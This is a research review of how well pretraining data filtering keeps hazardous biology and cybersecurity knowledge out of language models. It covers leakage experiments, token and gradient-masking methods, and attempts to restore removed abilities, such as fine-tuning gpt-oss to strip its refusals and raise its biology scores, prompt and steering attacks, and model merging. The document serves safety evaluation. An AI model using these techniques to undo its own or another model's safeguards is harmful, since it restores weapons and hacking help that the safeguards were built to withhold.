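Knowing that a developer filtered its training data reveals little about how well the filter worked. Meta, for example, lists data filtering as the first of the protections built into Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026. Yet Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* reports that the model scored 88.4 percent on WMDP-Bio and concludes that, without further safeguards, it would likely reach the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. The filter may have targeted a much narrower set of documents than the topics in WMDP-Bio, it may have missed a lot, or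 the model may have worked out the answers from ordinary science. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the score of an unfiltered version.

Developers of biological models are more specific about what they leave out. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excludes a large set of viral proteins. Outsiders can therefore test each model on the categories its developers excluded.

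Developers of general language models may have good reason to keep their word lists and classifiers secret, since these could show an attacker what to look for. But they could publish the results of a paired test, as Anthropic did, without revealing the filter. The computing contract for all of the *Deep Ignorance* pretraining runs cost $476,000, which the largest companies could easily afford.

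## How much missed material is enough for a model to learn from?

A filter can remove nearly all the text on a subject and still leave a model with much of what it would have learned. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a corpus that kept only 3 percent of its text about the programming language Rust. The model predicted Rust terms with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 76 percent for a model trained on the full corpus. Only 18 percent of the Rust functions it wrote compiled, compared with 45 percent for the full-corpus model.

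Researchers have begun to measure how a model's abilities vary with the amount of text that filters miss, using harmless subjects such as chess, medicine and Spanish as stand-ins for restricted material. Their results suggest that the first few percent of missed text matter most. Researchers have not yet settled whether a larger model can learn from fewer missed documents.

### The curve between leakage and capability

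The most direct measurements come from chess. Marosi and Antal trained small language models on records of games and varied the share of replies to check that the models learned from. A king is in check on about 7 percent of boards. Every move was included in the models' input, but the training process ignored the replies to check outside the chosen share. The team then measured how much probability each model gave to legal replies, compared with moves that leave the king in check.

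If a share *f* of the replies counts in training, the odds of a legal reply are

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Here odds(1) comes from a model trained on all the replies and odds(0) from a model trained on none, and all the models must be equally good at predicting the other moves. A model trained on none of the replies still learns something about check from ordinary moves. Marosi and Antal call this contribution corpus support, τ, and measure it relative to what the replies themselves add. Leaving in a share *f* then multiplies the fully trained model's odds by

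(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Corpus support fell from about 0.15 in weaker chess models to about 0.015 in the best ones. The table shows the formula's results for a position where a fully trained model would give legal replies a 90 percent probability, or odds of 9 to 1.

| Share of examples left in | Probability if τ = 0.15 | Probability if τ = 0.015 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 84% | 82% |
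| 10% | 66% | 50% |
| 1% | 56% | 18% |
| 0% | 54% | 12% |

Removing half the examples makes little difference. Raising a filter's recall from 90 to 99 percent lowers the probability from 50 to 18 percent when corpus support is low. It achieves much less when support is high, because the model learns most of the skill from other text.

The formula also worked for naming the capitals of countries, a factual skill, in 7-billion-parameter models when 30 percent of the examples counted. Its predictions were closer to the measured results than two training runs of the same design were to each other. It was less accurate for six other skills, where its typical error in the odds ranged from a factor of 1.3 to 5.5. Each of those skills needed its own fitted constants, so nobody could use the table to predict what a particular hazard filter would achieve.

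Ignoring replies during training is not quite the same as removing documents, because the model still reads the replies. But removing whole games that contained a check produced 78 to 87 percent of the same delay in learning the skill. Models trained only on games without a check never saw a reply to one. At the first check of a new game, they still ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of cases, nearly as often as fully trained models (68 to 71 percent).

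The kind of example that leaks matters as well as the amount. Marosi and Antal further trained one of these models on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which no piece can block. The probability of a legal reply to such checks rose from 57 to 90 percent. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability of a legal reply fell from 39 to 35 percent. A hazard filter with high overall recall could therefore still leave a model competent in a narrow topic that the filter misses.

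Leaks also make a removed skill quicker to restore. Chess models that had trained on 3 percent of the replies needed a quarter as much further training to regain the skill as models that had trained on none. A model can score low on a test of a skill and still relearn it quickly. In one model trained on chemical formulas, the symbol for closing a ring had never counted in training, and the model gave it a probability of 0.04 percent where it was correct. Two training steps after the team restored those examples, the probability was 36 percent.

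### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Most hazard filters remove whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested filtering individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

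The token filter has two versions. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Medical text is spread thinly across the web. About 77 percent of the documents contained medical tokens, but the document classifier flagged only 18 percent of documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text while leaving medical sentences in the pages it keeps.

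To train such a filter, Rathi and Radford needed labels for individual tokens, not just for whole documents. They made these labels in four steps:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics.
2. One Claude model described each feature and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600.
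3. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter."
4. They trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, and used it to filter the corpus.

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages. To express the effect of filtering, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. They trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their prediction error on medical text against the computation used. For each filtered model, they found the point on this curve with the same error:

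slowdown = computation used by the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same error

For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. When training is lengthened in proportion to model size, as in this experiment, computation grows roughly with the square of model size. Token removal thus left a 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, while document filtering left it about as good as one with about 330 million.

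The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, since 22 million parameters is well below the smallest model in the main series. The measure also favors token filtering, which directly stops a model from learning to produce medical words. On two sets of medical exam questions, both kinds of filtering brought the largest models close to chance. The difference was clearer when the models had to write medical answers. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures), while document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering seems better, but by less than the two slowdowns suggest.

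### When the classifier makes mistakes

Rathi and Radford also tested how labeling errors affect filtering. They randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, so that medical tokens got through and harmless ones were lost, and trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. The classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11 percent of tokens, and flipping one label in ten would raise this to about 19 percent. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while each further increase did less additional damage. In the chess results, too, the first few percent of leaked examples had a large effect.

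A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that the filter removes nearly all the medical text, along with much of the harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains. But at any given model size, more aggressive filters also reduced performance on other subjects, so the approach suits a developer with computation and data to spare.

Text that gets through the filter early in training has a lasting effect, even if the model sees none of it later. When Rathi and Radford filtered data only during the last 60 percent of training, filtering was about a tenth as effective as when they filtered from the start.

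Random errors are an easy test of a filter because they let through a little of every medical subject, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as explanations in plain language. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also distinguishes systematic blind spots from the random label noise of earlier work. The knight-check result suggests that blind spots could be worse than the same number of random misses, since they may leave almost all the text on one topic in the training data.

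### Confining leaks to removable parameters

If some hazardous text will always get through, a developer can try to control where in the model its effects end up. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, do this with selective gradient masking. During training, a model normally computes a gradient for each parameter, which determines how the parameter should change. The method blocks some of these changes:

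1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiments this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 hidden units.
2. Divide the training text into examples labeled as unwanted, examples labeled as safe, and unlabeled examples.
3. On unwanted examples, update only the reserved parameters.
4. On safe examples, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
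5. On unlabeled examples, train the whole model normally.
6. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

Unwanted text that the classifier missed is in the unlabeled group, so it could change any parameter. But once the reserved parameters have begun to specialize in the subject, they already contribute much of the model's ability to predict such text, and further examples tend to change them most. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the gradients. The evidence is incomplete, because the other parameters also received sizable updates from unwanted text, and the team measured the gradients on a model trained with perfect labels.

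The main test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. The team deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabeled. To measure how much a model had learned from these stories, the team trained ordinary models on the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and looked for the amount that gave the same error on Spanish text as the model being tested.

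When the classifier missed 20 percent of the Spanish, 144 million tokens got through. After the team removed the reserved parameters, the 64-million-parameter model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, or 0.7 percent of the missed text. This percentage stayed between 0.5 and 2 for miss rates up to 40 percent. With ordinary filtering it would be 100, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

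Filtering matched selective gradient masking at removing Spanish only when the filter caught all the Spanish text. But with 1 percent of the Spanish unlabeled, the model trained with masking ended up only about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was after 80 percent of its training.

A second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, this time using Wikipedia's topic classifier, which makes natural errors. A weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on each group of subjects.

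| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 95% less | 96% less | 99% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% less | 67% less | 38% less |
| General subjects | 10% more | 15% more | 5% less |

In Rathi and Radford's terms, the slowdowns on biology were about 20-fold, 25-fold and 100-fold. The filtered models improved on general subjects because the saved training time went to other articles. Shilov and colleagues argue that their method, selective gradient masking, offers the best tradeoff, since it removed more biology than the strict filter with less damage to neighboring subjects. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology with far less damage than either. A developer would prefer selective gradient masking here only if the remaining few percent mattered a lot to them.

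It also gave no more tamper resistance than the strict filter. Both models needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to match the unfiltered model, while the model trained with the weak filter needed 85 million. A model that had learned biology and then had it removed by RMU, which scrambles how a trained model handles unwanted text, needed only 13 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method on subjects closer to real hazards. They added a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When only part of the data had labels, their 800-million-parameter model lost far more of the unwanted capabilities than a filtered model did. This supports the Spanish result on more realistic text. But they used only about half a million tokens per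 subject when trying to restore the capabilities, so the test is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

### Training against the unwanted text

The DETER method from Glarou and Jaggi adds a second step to document filtering. A classifier first removes the most medical 20 percent of the corpus. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, so that its predictions of them get worse.

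The table shows how many tokens of medical research text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. RMU was applied to the filtered models after pretraining.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter plus RMU | DETER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
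| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from threefold to twentyfold. The trend is less certain at the largest size, where Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker version of DETER and a stronger token filter to keep general performance comparable. They also pretrained only one model for each setting. Even the highest figure, about two million tokens, is 0.01 percent of that model's pretraining text. When they continued the attack longer, DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

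All these numbers are surprisingly small compared with the Wikipedia results, where a weakly filtered model of similar size needed 85 million tokens, about 700 times as many as the 224-million-parameter model here. Style probably explains part of the difference. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on web pages but tested on research papers, so further training on research papers also taught the models the format of the test. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had already learned the style. The low token counts for research papers may therefore exaggerate how quickly the models regained medical knowledge.

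Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the number of classifier errors. A missed medical document stays in the ordinary training text, so DETER can counteract it only if the effect of training against other medical documents carries over. Some of the effect evidently does, because at the smallest size DETER made medical knowledge harder to restore even without any filtering, though it worked better with a filter. DETER may also train the model against useful knowledge when the classifier wrongly flags harmless documents.

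### Do larger models need fewer leaked examples?

In three sets of experiments, filtering left larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts than smaller ones. Rathi and Radford tested medicine, Roland and colleagues tested four subjects in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues tested viral proteins. In the chess experiments, corpus support fell as models improved, which may explain the pattern because larger models usually improve further. When Marosi and Antal compared chess models that predicted other moves equally well, size made little difference.

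As filtered models get larger, they can improve on the removed subject even as they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Between the smallest and largest protein models, correlation with laboratory measurements of viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version and by 0.071 for the filtered version, about a third as much. A large filtered model can also do better on a removed subject than a small unfiltered one.

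The experiments also don't show how many leaked documents a larger model needs to learn from them. Rathi and Radford lengthened training in proportion to model size, as Roland and colleagues did. If a filter misses the same share of documents at both sizes, a model ten times as large is trained on ten times as many leaked ones. The finding that filtering works better at scale therefore applies to a fixed miss rate, not a fixed number of misses.

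Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to require more accurate classifiers. They cite research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant documents to change a model's behavior. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as models grew, so a fixed miss rate would become more dangerous with scale. The comparison is loose because poisoned documents are written to teach one specific behavior, while the documents a classifier misses usually cover many facts. In the team's tests of selective gradient masking, however, the share of missed Spanish that affected the final model fell as models grew, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

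*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether more extensive filtering is needed at scale. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their own trend could reverse if very capable models learn from a handful of leaked examples. To settle this, researchers would have to vary the number of leaked documents and the size of the model separately.

Studies also appear to conflict on whether larger models need more data to restore a removed capability. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring that data as a share of pretraining tokens, which fell with model size for medicine but rose for viral proteins. In the DETER experiments on medicine, document-filtered models of every size needed about 100,000 tokens. The share fell from 0.006 to 0.0005 percent mainly because the largest model had trained on nine times as much text as the smallest.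 Maiwald and colleagues gave all their protein models the same amount of pretraining, so the rising share means that the larger models did need more data. It is unknown whether text models would behave the same way with equal pretraining.

### How well the stand-ins represent hazardous knowledge

Researchers use stand-ins for hazardous text partly for safety and partly because small models learn too little about weapons for a filter to have a measurable effect. Most of these stand-ins are much more common than hazardous text is likely to be.

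| Stand-in | Experiment | Share of unfiltered training text |
|---|---|---:|
| Spanish | Shilov and colleagues | About 60% of tokens |
| Medicine | Rathi and Radford | 18% of documents |
| Biology | Shilov and colleagues | 3.7% of tokens |
| Virology | Roland and colleagues | About 0.25% of tokens |
| Rust | Marosi and Antal | 0.22% of tokens |

The same miss rate lets through more text when the restricted material is more common. Missing 1 percent of the Spanish stories lets through about 7 million tokens, while missing 1 percent of the Rust text would let through about 86,000. For a rare hazard, even a mediocre filter may leave too little text for a small model to learn from. But the Rust experiment gives reason not to rely on this. The 3 percent of Rust text that remained came to 259,000 tokens, about the length of two novels, and the model still learned a good deal. Some of that knowledge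 probably came from similar programming languages, and the result rests on a single training run.

Overlap with other subjects matters just as much. Spanish shares little vocabulary with English, so a model can learn almost none of it from English stories. Spanish is therefore a poor guide to dangerous biology, which overlaps heavily with ordinary biology. Medicine is a better guide because it overlaps more with other subjects. In the chess experiments, ignoring moves in related positions, where the king was not in check but a careless move would expose it, reduced corpus support by 63 percent. Ignoring random groups of positions reduced it by 19 or 33 percent, depending on group size.

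Medicine and biology are also very broad, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors. An average score across thousands of medical facts falls when a model misses most of them, but someone trying to build a weapon may need only a few specific steps, which a single leaked document could contain. These experiments mostly measured how well a model predicted text or answered exam questions, and none measured whether it could help with such a task.

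## What safety guarantee can data filtering support?

Data filtering can support a claim about what a developer did to its training data and, if experts read enough of that data, a claim about how much hazardous text remains. To show that the finished model is safe, the developer also has to test it and let people try to restore what the filter removed. The Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data while training Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and alter). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model still scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without these measures.

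### Four claims of increasing strength

A developer that says it filtered hazardous data could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| We applied a stated filter | The filter's code and threshold, plus a verifiable record of training | The filter covered everything the model trained on |
| Less than a stated share of the corpus is hazardous | Expert reading of a random sample from the filtered corpus | The experts recognize hazardous text when they see it |
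| The model fails tests of the capability | Tests of filtered and unfiltered versions, with serious attempts to draw out hidden knowledge | A model that fails the test can't help with the real task |
| Restoring the capability costs at least a stated amount | Attacks by outside experts with a stated budget, data and tools | Nobody will find a cheaper attack |

The claims about the model matter most for safety, and a developer could establish them without filtering any data, for instance if the model is too small to have learned the skill. The claims about the data are easier to establish, but both can be true even if the model is dangerous.

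Outsiders usually have to take a developer's word that it ran a filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a possible remedy called proof of training, in which a developer uses cryptographic records to prove how it trained a model while keeping the details private. The proof would have to cover every stage of training, as Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security-related data from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and from reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro therefore probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining.

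When a random sample is clean, the 3/*n* bound on leakage applies to hazards as well as licenses. But experts can disagree about whether a biology paper is hazardous, so whether a sample counts as clean depends on who reads it. The bound also counts all missed documents equally, while misses tend to cluster in text unlike the examples used to build the filter, such as text in other languages.

Suppose a corpus contains 100,000 hazardous documents, 1,000 of them in a language the filter handles badly. If the filter catches 20 percent of those and 99 percent of the rest, its overall recall is 98.2 percent. But 800 of the 1,000 documents in that language remain, which may be enough for a model that can process the language to learn the subject. A reviewer could find this gap by sampling each language and type of source separately, but only if she thought to include that language.

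### What a failed test says about the model

A model can fail a test because it refuses to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on a set of long-form biology questions (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training to stop the refusals and improve its performance in biology, it scored above the human experts. A developer who wants to show that a model lacks knowledge therefore has to test a version that doesn't refuse.

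Even without refusals, the results depend heavily on the choice of test. The same model remained worse than the experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after OpenAI trained it on protocols with deliberately introduced errors. It would have seemed far more dangerous to someone who looked only at the long-form questions than to someone who looked only at the protocols.

WMDP-Bio, the test behind most of the filtering results, is easier than either. A typical question asks which viral vectors (viruses adapted to carry genes) work in both dividing and non-dividing cells. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that the test measures factual knowledge and that helping with a weapon may require other abilities, such as interpreting images or using software tools. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks these facts, but weaker evidence that it couldn't help someone who looked them up.

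The way a model is tested also affects the result. The *Deep Ignorance* team put 16 solved questions in the prompt before each new one. The filtered models held up better than the unfiltered model but worse than models with circuit breaking, the safeguard that scrambles a model's handling of hazardous text. In another attack, the team used 32 practice questions to find a change to the models' internal activity that produced correct answers. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version of the test but failed when each answer was scored separately. The team suspects that the attack taught the models to take multiple-choice tests rather than uncovering any knowledge of biology.

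Researchers can also look for knowledge that doesn't appear in a model's answers. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a way to do this for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data. The tester trains simple programs called probes on the model's internal activity to see whether they can predict how harmful a virus is or what a mutation does. The tester then trains Evo 2 on the excluded viruses and repeats the measurements. If a probe succeeds before that further training, the model already contains useful information, even if its ordinary output doesn't show it.

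### Can a capable model work out what was removed?

People worked out the hazardous parts of biology from the rest of science, so a sufficiently capable model might do the same from a filtered corpus. *Open Technical Problems* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from data that passed a filter. Smaller experiments give some reason for concern because they show that language models can combine facts scattered across their training data into conclusions that no single document states.

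OpenAI's evidence on this point is weaker than it first appears. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that performs about as well on general tests, after training both in the same way not to refuse. The two models' biology scores were similar, although gpt-oss had trained on half as much biology-related data. *Open Technical Problems* cites this as a case in which filtering was ineffective.

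But removing half the data is a very mild filter. In the chess experiments by Marosi and Antal, removing half of the relevant examples also made little difference, and most of the loss came from removing the last few percent. The OpenAI result is therefore good evidence against halving a dataset, but it provides little information about removing nearly all of it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's separate filter for removing text about weapons.

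The Moonshot result is more worrying because the model is much more capable. Each task in the company's test involves a recently disclosed vulnerability in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has to take control of the program while its usual defenses are on. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed within three attempts, from 9.5 to 19.0 percent, but the filtered model still solved about four tasks in five.

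It was also substantially better at these tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which was already dangerous in some settings. The US standards agency NIST reports that K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. NIST concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

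Moonshot's general improvements from K3 to K3.1 Pro thus appear to have added more hacking ability than the data removal took away. Maier reports that the company saw this ability rise steadily as it increased post-training, and traced it to security content within general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. The ability that remained after the company removed both could have come from ordinary programming skill, from K3's pretraining, or from security material that the company missed. The result shows that removing the data at later stages was not enough, but outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, so it doesn't prove that the model inferred what was missing.

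Labels may become less reliable as models improve. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used models far more capable than the ones they were training to decide which text was medical. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to label its data. A filter that relies on a weaker model's labels might miss text that only the new model could put to dangerous use. Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier removes text related to a subject, whereas an ideal filter would remove exactly the text that improves a dangerous ability.

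A direct test would compare two very large models trained from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Most published experiments of this kind have used models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 400 times as many, although it activates only some of them at a time.

### Restoring the capability with data or tools

*Deep Ignorance* provides the best published evidence that filtering makes a language model's dangerous knowledge harder to restore. Its longest attack still left the filtered models behind the unfiltered one, but that attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs (the processors used to train AI models). The paper acknowledges that anyone who can run 100 training steps probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands more.

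The stated cost of an attack therefore has to include the data. The team expects that suitable documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help, but *Open Technical Problems* calls it unclear whether data is a meaningful obstacle. To state a cost, a developer would need to repeat the attack with small, cheap and poorly chosen collections of documents.

Developers of safeguards added after pretraining often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defenses, the best hold for only several hundred training steps. Filtering may do better, but this record is a good reason to discount results from teams that tested their own work. Attackers also have options that researchers have barely tried against tamper-resistant models, such as merging a filtered model with another one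 or training it to imitate a model that has the missing knowledge.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss comes closest to the form such a claim should take. Wallace and colleagues described a technically skilled attacker who can collect relevant data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the model, which had access to a web browser, as capable in biology as they could. On OpenAI's tests, the resulting model scored one point higher than o3, a hosted OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the others. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average.

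This attack is much more demanding than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and it allows web search. But measuring how much harder the filter made the attack would require running the same attack on an unfiltered version.

Search tools are a particular problem because a filtered model can still use hazardous text that appears in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* offers the partial defense that anyone able to give a model a search tool could use the tool without the model. That argument was more convincing for the chatbots of early 2025 than it is for agents that can search, read and compare hundreds of papers without supervision.

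A better defense of filtering is that a model may be worse at searching for information on a subject it knows little about. Human experts find answers in their field more easily than beginners because they know what to look for and which sources to trust. If the same is true of models, filtering would still reduce the help that a model with a browser can give. *Open Technical Problems* found no direct test of this in large models. A company that already has filtered and unfiltered versions of a model could run one fairly easily, and the result would matter more than another multiple-choice score.

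### Is filtering worth the cost?

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, because it is one of the few safeguards that remain in the weights after users modify them. A company that hosts its model can check users' identities, block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. But someone who downloads the weights can switch off separate safety software, and the developer can't recall the copies. Refusal training also offers little protection. Wallace and colleagues nearly eliminated gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests with a short round of further training, without reducing its general abilities.

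Filtering can also help hosted models. No system for blocking dangerous requests catches all of them, and an attacker who gets past it, or steals the weights, gains less if dangerous material was filtered out of the model's training data.

Critics answer that an effective filter would have to remove a large part of biology and chemistry from the training data, including useful science. They also argue that hosted models already have safeguards that a company can update when it discovers a new attack. A pretraining filter is much harder to correct, because a developer may learn that it failed only after a long training run and then have to start again.

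The evidence is mixed on how much filtering harms a model's knowledge of other science. The strict biology filter that Shilov and colleagues tested badly damaged the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects. Anthropic's filter did no significant damage, but the model kept most of its advantage over guessing on the targeted material. *Deep Ignorance* reduced the damage from its filter by replacing removed documents with others that contained the listed terms but that the classifier had judged harmless. None of these experiments tested whether a filtered model could still help a working biologist, which is the ability critics most worry about losing.

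A company could avoid part of the conflict by training two versions of a model. It would pretrain the public version on filtered data, then continue training a copy on the removed text for registered scientists. This works for a hosted model, where the company controls who uses each version. It depends on further training to restore the knowledge, and that same possibility makes filtering a limited safeguard for open weights.

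Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Filtering out all knowledge of vulnerabilities would remove this benefit too.

Filtering also does not reliably improve how a model behaves. Other teams have filtered toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data, and some of their models resisted certain attacks less well than unfiltered ones after both had safety training. One proposed explanation is that a model has to know something about harmful behavior to avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this applies to general tendencies, such as willingness to comply with a harmful request, but not to precise technical facts, which a model can learn only from a small part of the corpus. The explanation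 fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it directly.

The critics are probably right that a company hosting a model shouldn't rely on filtering in place of monitoring. With open-weight models, most alternatives to filtering are lost once the weights are released, so making an attack even modestly harder may be worth a small loss in the model's biology ability. But a developer that treats filtering as sufficient could release a model it would otherwise have held back, which would increase the risk.

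### What safety frameworks and regulators credit

No major developer's framework appears to treat filtering alone as evidence that a model is below a danger threshold. *Deep Ignorance* lists Anthropic among the companies that have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, which Anthropic did in the documentation for Claude Opus 4. It still activated stricter protections for that model in 2025 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Meta filtered the data for Muse Spark but likewise judged that the model would probably reach its high-risk category without further safeguards.

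Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues report that the attack tests contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They compared the attacked model with o3, which OpenAI had judged below the threshold, and with open-weight models already available. They cite the filter as background. According to *Open Technical Problems*, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported an attack test of this kind before release.

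Moonshot relies on filtering more directly. The company says it aims not to release open weights that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and it removed the cybersecurity data with that aim. Its evidence is the comparison with the unfiltered version. According to Maier, the company also says that some closed models released at least three months earlier are still ahead of K3.1 Pro.

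This rule judges open models relative to hosted ones, so if hosted models keep improving, it will allow Moonshot to release ever more capable open models, even if the filter removes no more than it does now. The reasoning is sound if defenders use the better hosted models to fix their software first. It fails for organizations that don't, which are the weakly defended ones that K3 could already attack.

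Regulators seem to give filtering no special credit either. In October 2026, China proposed export controls based on what AI technology can do. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The EU's template for training summaries doesn't cover how well a company's filters work.

A developer could make a stronger argument with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that resistance to many kinds of tampering could support a case based on inability, meaning that the model can't do the harmful task even when someone tries to make it. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to specify which attackers the case covers and for how long, because the weights stay available while attack methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Maier suggests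 that any developer could start by publishing the same comparison as Moonshot, with and without the removed data.
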